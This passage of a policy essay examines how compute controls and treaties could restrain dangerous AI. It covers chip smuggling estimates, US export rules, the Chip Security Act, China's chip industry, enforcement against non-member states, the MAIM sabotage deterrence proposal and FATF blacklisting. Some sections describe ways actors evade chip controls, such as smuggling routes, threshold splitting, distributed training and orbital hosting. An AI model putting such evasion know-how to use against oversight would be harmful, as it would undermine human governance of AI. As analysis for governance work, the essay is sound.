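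The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median estimate of 466,000 chips and a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar figure of 452,000, but in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's median in H100-equivalents is about 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

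Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. The first started with indictments and news reports about chips that had gone missing outside China, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total for allegations that might be false and increased it for undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put at between 10 and 80 per cent.

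Other estimates look similar, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from a CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed much of its grey-market model from CNAS. Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it.

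*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces several smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert them. Kondi blames gaps in how jurisdictions coordinate and enforce their rules, so smugglers exploit the same differences between countries that companies exploit when they move to a permissive host.

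A leak of 3 per cent may be tolerable if the aim is to slow a competitor. But 466,000 chips would be enough for at least four training runs at the top of Barnett's range, if one organisation could gather them in one place. A ban meant to prevent even one catastrophic run would have to leak far less.

### The American rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such companies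 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At full speed, they would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP but only about 15 days to complete one of 10^24, the size above which MIRI's treaty would ban training. A limit meant to keep a rival from training frontier models can therefore allow runs that a strict safety regime would forbid.

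The threshold applies to one data centre, or to several that operate as a single linked system. A company might try to stay below it by renting from many unconnected suppliers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed, so they can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian company would need.

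BIS says it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may restrict their imports or access to chips. It will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how strictly officials apply it.

The same rule formally repeals President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system but never came into use. According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal removes the export category for AI model weights. The United States has given up this planned control on model weights while tightening its controls on chips.

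### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. Under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to require exporters to use a *chip security mechanism*. This could be a ping-based check, an inspection or another method that reliably shows whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden.

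In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, and that the first deadline was originally 180 days. Requirements for more advanced mechanisms might not arrive until four years after the bill becomes law. The bill would allow but not require officials to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, notes that such a record could help verify a later treaty.

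Chip companies oppose the bill. In March, their trade association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its own tracking plans make Foster's account more believable.

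The bill does not require on-chip limits. *The Chip Security Act*, by supporters of the bill at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring them.

In July 2026 American lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding stronger chip restrictions (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip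 Measures for Defense Bill*). Congress has not yet enacted the Chip Security Act.

### Who gains power from a chokepoint?

Chip controls avoid a world government in one important sense, because the states that hold the chokepoints cannot use them to collect taxes abroad, run foreign courts or arrest foreign citizens. These states also need each other, because no country makes an advanced AI chip alone. For example, the Dutch government can refuse to license exports of lithography machines, and South Korea can withhold memory.

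In practice the United States has far more influence than the others. The November rule lets officials in Washington decide which customers a data centre in Singapore may serve, and nobody in Singapore can vote them out. The more a country's hospitals and businesses depend on AI, the more it would lose by defying those officials. Control over chips could then give them power over much else, as Caplan feared would happen with an environmental agency.

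Governments that control the chip supply chain can also exempt themselves. None of these American rules limits what OpenAI or Anthropic may train in the United States, where most leading developers work. They may even make permanent rule more likely, since a government that kept chips from everyone else while its own developers raced ahead would be more likely to gain a decisive lead.

Control would be more even-handed if the United States and China inspected each other's sites, as under MIRI's draft treaty. Barnett cites the precedent of the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But mutual inspection needs a treaty and a body to run it, so it is still coordinated control, though with a smaller enforcer than a world government.

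### China's rival supply chain

A country that others can cut off from chips has a strong reason to make its own. China cannot buy EUV machines, but it has several hundred older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. Its factories can make finer circuits with these by printing a layer in several passes, though this costs more and spoils more chips. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says that these older machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026, a die being the piece of silicon at the heart of a processor.

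Millions of dies will yield fewer finished AI chips, because each Huawei Ascend 910C uses two dies, some dies will be faulty, and each finished chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. AEI also argues for tighter controls on the older machines, so it has a reason to stress what they can do. Even so, its forecast suggests that controls on EUV machines alone have not stopped China from making near-frontier chips.

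Relaxing the controls has not persuaded China to stop building its own chip supply chain either. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to sell China Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H100. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that these sales help Chinese developers in the short term but do not appear to weaken China's drive to build its own supply chain. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Beijing seems willing to accept delays to avoid depending on American chips.

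The controls probably sped up this effort, but China had already made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the main restrictions. Nobody can say how much weaker its chip industry would now be without the controls.

A second supply chain would end America's ability to stop a Chinese project by withholding chips, but the two countries could still restrain AI together, since they would control nearly all chip production between them. Restraining it would become much harder if several more countries learned to make advanced chips, or if China sold its own to anyone who asked.

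### Ways to need fewer chips, or to hide them

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get round any single point of control. Better algorithms are the most general way to do this. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A hundredfold reduction would take about four years at the low end of that range and just over a year at the high end, so nobody can say with confidence how long chip controls would remain effective.

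*Distributed training* spreads a single training run over many small sites. Normally the chips exchange data constantly and need very fast connections, but newer methods let each site train separately and share its results only occasionally. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used in a frontier run.

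MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Carrying out a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days on clusters of that size would take over 700 of them, costing about $360 million, even if no time were lost to communication. A government or a large company could afford that, but a small group could not, and anyone who tried would have to keep hundreds of sites secret. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though the second idea would take inspectors back towards watching ordinary people's communications.

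Data centres in orbit are still at an early stage. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025, and Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Large satellites are easy to track from the ground but almost impossible to inspect. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so a permissive state could offer to register orbital data centres. Its customers would still need chips and a rocket, and few companies can launch heavy satellites cheaply.

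### Is the window closing?

*The Closing Window* describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could recover from each.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult to reverse | Widely scattered chips; more diffuse chip production; distributed training; dependence on AI |
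| Reversible | AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements, but the order makes sense because governments can change their minds about inspections, while nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm.

The case for acting quickly is weaker for chips than for algorithms. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chips sold over the next two years would make up about 84 per cent of the computing power in use, even if no old chips wore out. A government that tracked only new chips would therefore soon cover most of the total. But the remaining 16 per cent would include every untracked chip in the world today. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at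 the end of 2025, enough for about 220 training runs of 100,000 chips each.

Barnett recommends that governments find existing stockpiles of chips and equip new chips with location checks that nobody can turn off. A chip would work only if its location was verified. This requirement goes well beyond the Chip Security Act and amounts to the kind of kill switch that Nvidia opposes. He also wants governments to keep chip production concentrated and to encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of owning chips.

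These measures may be cheap, but they would leave more of the world's computing power with a few American companies and the government that regulates them, which would make it easier for one of them to dominate. Sharing the keys among several governments might reduce that danger, but no such system is ready.

Barnett's argument that the point of no return may be impossible to recognise could, on its own, justify almost any control at any time. It is a stronger argument for measures that governments can later undo, such as a registry, than for permanent locks on every chip. Neither a registry nor locks would bind a state that refused to let inspectors in and already had enough chips or could make its own. Other governments could then use only persuasion, sanctions or force.

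## Enforcing a safety regime on states that never joined

A state that refuses to join a safety regime has a strong legal position. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on an obligation only by accepting it in writing. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a legal commentary on the matching rule in a later convention, calls the Article 34 rule a fundamental principle of international law. It reports that the lawyers who drafted the rule argued mainly about its consequences and exceptions.

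A treaty rule can bind states that never joined if it becomes custom, meaning that states generally follow it because they believe the law requires them to. But custom usually takes years to form, and a state that objects from the start can often avoid being bound. Governments also cannot bind a state by forcing it to sign, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained by the threat or use of force in breach of the United Nations Charter.

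Governments that want to stop a non-member state's AI project can make that state worse off if it refuses to stop, look for a legal basis other than the treaty, or act without the state's consent.

### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members from 1990, and stop exporting the chemicals to non-members from 1993. They later also banned imports from non-members of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Two dozen countries signed at first, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. South Korea, which had been expanding its own production, joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports.

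Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members were essential. Once most of a country's trading partners had joined, staying out cost more than complying, so members rarely had to carry out the threat. But the protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for much of their transition. China and India joined only after members had agreed to the fund. Substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals were also fairly cheap, so the protocol is an easy test of trade restrictions.

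MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains similar restrictions. It would normally let members buy AI chips from each other but prevent outsiders from buying any. Outsiders would also need permission to buy any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the main processors of nearly all recent phones and laptops. They could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries, unless members forbade that too.

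The economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff wouldn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making a product, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

Nordhaus simulated 15 regions, each of which joined only if it gained by joining. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions did almost nothing about emissions. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff, the highest he tried, did not keep every region in, because complying cost some regions more than the penalty.

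A tariff might also work on a small country that hosts dangerous AI for money. The permissive host in the earlier example gained about $5 billion. If it exports $150 billion of goods a year, a 3 per cent tariff would cost it up to $4.5 billion a year and could cancel that gain in little more than a year. The same tariff would hardly matter to a government that expected AI to make it the most powerful state in the world.

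Nordhaus's model leaves out retaliation. Achim Hagen and Jan Schneider found in 2021 that if outsiders respond with their own tariffs, a small club can collapse, although a large one may survive. A uniform tariff would also break World Trade Organization rules, as Nordhaus accepts, so governments would have to change those rules first. The tariff would also hurt exporters and their workers, who may have had no say in their government's refusal to join.

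### Binding every state through the Security Council

Members of the United Nations agree to carry out the decisions of its Security Council, so the Council can bind a state that has refused a particular treaty. It did this in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to make it illegal to help terrorists and other private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Investigators had recently exposed a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India and Pakistan had never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but both passed new export-control laws within fifteen months of the resolution.

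A resolution like the Security Council's Resolution 1540 could require every government to stop private groups from training AI to design pandemic viruses. It would do less to restrain governments themselves, because Resolution 1540 does not cover states' own weapons programmes and sets no penalty for a state that neglects its duties. Some governments also objected in 2004 that the Council's fifteen members were making law for the whole world.

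The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a UN Security Council resolution, so the two leading AI states could block any measure against themselves or a country they wanted to protect. A veto can also weaken enforcement that has already begun. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

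### Refusing supplies and stopping shipments

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell. Around the same time, the United States pressured France into cancelling sales of plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

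Pakistan got around nuclear export controls by using centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had copied while working in the Netherlands and buying parts from companies in several countries. The exporting states also made exceptions for political reasons. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction, although India was still outside the NPT.

Governments have sometimes stopped shipments at sea. In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it continue because no law prohibited the sale. The next year the United States and ten other countries began to cooperate on interception, and that October they diverted a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December, although it had been negotiating since March. By then Khan's network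 had been selling nuclear technology for about sixteen years. Searching ships might find smuggled AI chips, but not copied model weights.

### The four countries that escaped

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The NPT probably helped keep the number down, as did American promises to defend allies that didn't build their own. Four failures in more than fifty years would be a good record for most treaties. But MIRI's draft treats even one superintelligence built by an outsider as a danger comparable to a large nuclear war, so a record like the NPT's would be disastrous by its standard.

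Enforcement against these countries has also given way to other interests. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after they tested weapons in 1998, but lifted most of them in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor but decided not to, largely because a war could have devastated Seoul. It instead negotiated a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, during which North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium.

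### What military strikes delayed and provoked

In June 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq began a determined, secret weapons programme only after losing it. Iraq had still not built a bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list at the start of that war. Inspectors, whom Iraq had to admit after losing the war, found more than twenty and did most of the dismantling.

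Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 is the strongest example in favor of military strikes, since Syria is not known to have tried again. Syria had depended on North Korean help and had put most of its effort into one building. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's government not to retaliate. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, so the strike may not be the only reason it never rebuilt.

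Iran belongs to the NPT, so its case concerns enforcement against a member. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated up to two years.

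Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into the bombed sites since the strikes. In the quarter before its November 2026 board meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. It also does not know what happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. Just before the strikes, it estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

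On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The strikes have also strengthened calls for Iran to leave the NPT. On 18 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end a further war, but American forces were striking Iran again by early July. A senior Iranian lawmaker then said another attack could lead Iran to leave the NPT and change its nuclear doctrine (Xinhua, *Iran could pull out of NPT, change nuclear doctrine if U.S. attacks*, 2026). In September lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's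 Presiding Board*, 2026). They were still debating withdrawal in mid-November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports that Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, which is weapons grade.

These may be bargaining threats, and nobody knows what Iran would have done without the strikes. But the strikes made the remaining programme much harder to observe, so it is hard to tell how much time the attack gained.

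None of the countries bombed had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas North Korea and Pakistan have them and have kept their programmes. An AI regime would probably face the same limit. It could threaten force against a small state with lax AI rules, but hardly against a nuclear-armed state that hadn't joined.

If its owner could not replace the chips, destroying a large AI data centre could have a lasting effect, as in Syria. A trained model's weights are more like Iran's missing uranium, because their owner can move them before an attack. Unlike uranium, weights can also be copied.

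### Force under MIRI's draft treaty

Under Article XII of MIRI's draft, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike.

The draft limits this power. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members promise not to retaliate. MIRI says existing treaties often leave such threats unspoken, but stating them openly makes deterrence clearer and allows the treaty to restrict their use.

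The legal basis for striking a non-member is weak. MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run that might contribute to superintelligence years later is much more remote. The members' promise not to treat a strike as aggression cannot bind the target, which never signed. The promise might not be valid among the members either, because the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with the most basic rules of international law, and the ban on aggression is widely considered one of them.

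The safeguards are also weaker than they look. A member may attack without the Executive Council's permission, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft also treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence, so its terms could make a non-member a target over a run that cost about $560,000. A strike on such a small project would probably be disproportionate, but the attacker would judge that before the Council did.

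### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage could also deter states without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start covertly and, if necessary, escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Each state would know this in advance and so would not try.

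Hendrycks and his co-authors think this kind of deterrence would arise naturally but need maintenance. They recommend that the United States and China communicate, observe each other's projects and build data centres away from cities, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a possible red line because he expects it to take months to produce superintelligence, leaving time to intervene.

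MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds problems with all of them.

| Condition | Problem for MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the forbidden goal without crossing the red line | Automated research might lead to superintelligence before rivals could react |
| Rivals can tell when somebody crosses it | Progress is gradual and takes place inside another country's companies |
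| Everyone knows where the line is | Models that get better at ordinary programming also get better at AI research |
| Rivals are able to carry out the threat | Sabotage probably delays a project without stopping it |
| Rivals are willing to carry it out | An open attack could start a war |
| The penalty outweighs the possible gain | A delay is a small price for a chance to dominate the world |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Fear of losing could make leaders gamble, although uncertainty could also make them cautious |

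Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, suggests what sabotage can achieve. MIRI cites an estimate that it affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. If an AI developer lost the same share of its chips, a training run planned for 100 days would take about 112 days. In two tabletop exercises described by MIRI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. MIRI admits that two exercises are a small sample.

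Observation may be the hardest problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains mathematically why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to AI. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs *I* and destroys the enemy's weapons with probability π. Success is worth *V*, and failure leads to retaliation that costs *D*. The strike is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than

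(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a state with a 90 per cent chance of success should strike for any prize worth more than about 12. With a 10 per cent chance, the prize would have to be worth more than 910. A credible threat of retaliation therefore makes waiting safe. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting is dangerous because the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate.

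Under MAIM, states would try to restore the missing threat by attacking projects before they finish. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that governments could also misjudge who is ahead, because AI is much harder to count than missiles. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney fear confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because nobody has agreed on rules for them.

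Supporters reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the race to superintelligence creates these tensions whether or not governments adopt MAIM. A state that fears permanent defeat will consider sabotage anyway, they argue, so governments might as well prepare for it and try to make it less dangerous. This is a good reason for hotlines and agreed red lines, but does not show that sabotage would work. MIRI prefers a red line that is easier to see and comes much earlier, such as making advanced chips or gathering enough of them for a frontier training run.

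### Refusing to join is not the same as building dangerous AI

India refused to join the NPT largely because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else from acquiring them. A government could have similar objections to an AI treaty run by the United States and China, even if it didn't want to build dangerous AI.

Other governments have a much stronger legal case against a state that builds dangerous AI than against one that merely refuses to join a safety regime, since refusing breaks no rule that binds it. Even without a treaty, a state may not knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. A state that hosts an AI project likely to cause a global catastrophe arguably breaks the same rule. But the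 court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by clearing the mines itself, so a state's failure to prevent harm does not automatically entitle others to use force.

Robert Nozick applied his rule about compensation to a similar case, in which most people belong to one protection agency but a few refuse to join. The agency may stop those few from endangering its members, but nothing in his argument allows it to punish them just for staying out.

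Some regimes already distinguish between refusing to join and breaking the rules. The Montreal Protocol let members trade normally with an outsider that obeyed the rules and reported its data. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. MIRI's draft suggests a similar arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The draft would deny AI chips to other outsiders even if they were doing nothing dangerous, but it would allow force only against those whose activities appeared dangerous.

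A non-member state that refuses all inspections is the hardest case, because it may be hiding a dangerous project or just guarding its secrets. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, claiming that it possessed banned weapons. Investigators later found that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

Such mistakes are likely when few of the suspects are guilty. Suppose twenty outsiders refuse inspections and one of them has a forbidden AI project. Intelligence agencies have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that project and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the other nineteen. On average they will raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about 70 per cent of the states they accuse will be innocent. These numbers are invented, but they show why an alarm should lead to an inspection before any attack. An outsider is more likely to admit inspectors if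 it does not have to accept the rest of the treaty.

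## What pressure on financial havens achieved

Since 1989, rich countries have induced more than a hundred governments, largely without force, to tighten their laws on criminal money and to report foreigners' bank accounts. Like a permissive host for AI, a financial haven earns fees or taxes from business that other countries restrict, while those countries bear most of the harm. The campaigns against money laundering, bank secrecy and very low corporate taxes used different methods, and some worked much better than others.

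### How a list becomes a penalty

The G7 countries and a few others set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop drug dealers from laundering their profits. It has about forty members, its standards are not legally binding, and it cannot fine anyone. Yet its network now includes more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026), because most other countries have joined regional bodies that promise to follow its standards.

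The FATF relies on peer evaluation. Roughly once a decade, experts from other governments and international organisations visit a country, compare its laws with the FATF's standards and rate how well the laws work. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve, and if it does not improve enough, the FATF publishes its name. Countries on the *grey list* have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed dates under closer monitoring. The *blacklist* is for high-risk countries that have not done enough, and the FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the worst of them. After the June 2026 meeting, the grey list had 22 jurisdictions and the blacklist had North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026).

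Grey-listing carries no official sanctions. The political scientist Julia Morse, in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, explained how banks turn it into a penalty anyway:

1. National laws require banks to find out who their customers are and to check risky ones more closely. Regulators punish banks that fail. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches.
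2. The laws do not say exactly which customers are risky. A customer's country is a convenient clue, and a bank can easily add the FATF's lists to its risk formula.
3. Banks delay payments involving listed countries or charge more for them. Some banks leave altogether, because the extra checks cost more than the business earns.
4. Banks in the listed country lose money and press their own government to pass the laws that the FATF wants.

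The last step is unusual because banks usually lobby against regulation. The FATF also doesn't need police in the listed country, because foreign banks impose the penalty to protect themselves.

### What listing changed

In 2001 fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. About 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes much of this change to the current system of lists, which began in 2010.

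In Morse's data, a country that the FATF had not listed had about a 25 per cent chance of passing a strong law within five years, while almost every listed country passed one. Morse estimates that listed countries passed these laws at eight times the monthly rate of unlisted ones, which would raise a 25 per cent chance over five years to 90 per cent. None of the countries that the FATF went on to list had a strong law in 2009, compared with about a fifth of the others, but they then overtook unlisted countries such as Germany and Brazil.

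The evidence is observational, since the FATF lists countries because their laws are weak and tells them what to change before it will remove them. But the countries that depended most on cross-border banking complied fastest, as Morse's explanation predicts.

Passing a law is also easier than stopping a crime. Morse finds that terrorist attacks become less frequent and less deadly after a country adopts a strong law, but she does not claim that the law causes the decline. Nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder.

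### How much does listing cost?

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They used a statistical method called *lasso* to select which other influences on foreign investment to control for, such as interest rates, growth and exchange rates. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 4 per cent of GDP.

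Kida and Paetzold measured flows against quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $400 billion a year, or $100 billion a quarter, would receive about $7.6 billion less in a quarter. In a simpler analysis of the quarters around each listing, inflows fell sharply and then recovered, so the largest losses may not last. Money had also begun to leave a few quarters before the announcement, perhaps because local investors expected it.

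Newer estimates are smaller. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) combined a similar method with a comparison of flows just before and after the FATF published each decision, and found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. In the same $400 billion economy, that is $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a quarter, or between a sixth and a third of the earlier figure.

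The effect may be smaller still. Morse estimated that foreign banks' lending fell by about 15 per cent after listing, but only ten listed countries had enough data for that calculation. Across all 47 countries that the FATF listed in the period, the fall is only about 2 per cent and could easily be due to chance. Banks consult many other lists and can buy detailed information about individual customers, so a country's place on the FATF's list may add little to what they know.

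The lists would still be useful, because governments changed their laws to avoid a loss they expected. An AI regime could benefit from the same fear, but it would rely on a threat that might turn out to be weak.

### Penalties that nobody fully controls

The FATF cannot control how severely banks respond. For a time, no international bank would serve Nauru or Vanuatu, and in parts of the Caribbean only one bank still connects local businesses to the rest of the world. People in poor countries pay more to receive money from relatives abroad. The FATF has asked banks to judge risks individually instead of abandoning whole countries, but it cannot make them return. After a country leaves the grey list, inflows recover only 40 to 70 per cent of what they lost, according to Lagarda and Verastegui.

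Most countries also have no direct vote on the FATF's standards. Its remit has grown from drug money to include terrorist financing, cryptocurrency and the financing of weapons programmes. Some authoritarian governments have used its rules against their critics. An AI regime that relied on similar lists could have too much power over countries that had no part in writing its rules, even without a world police force.

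### Treaties that moved the money

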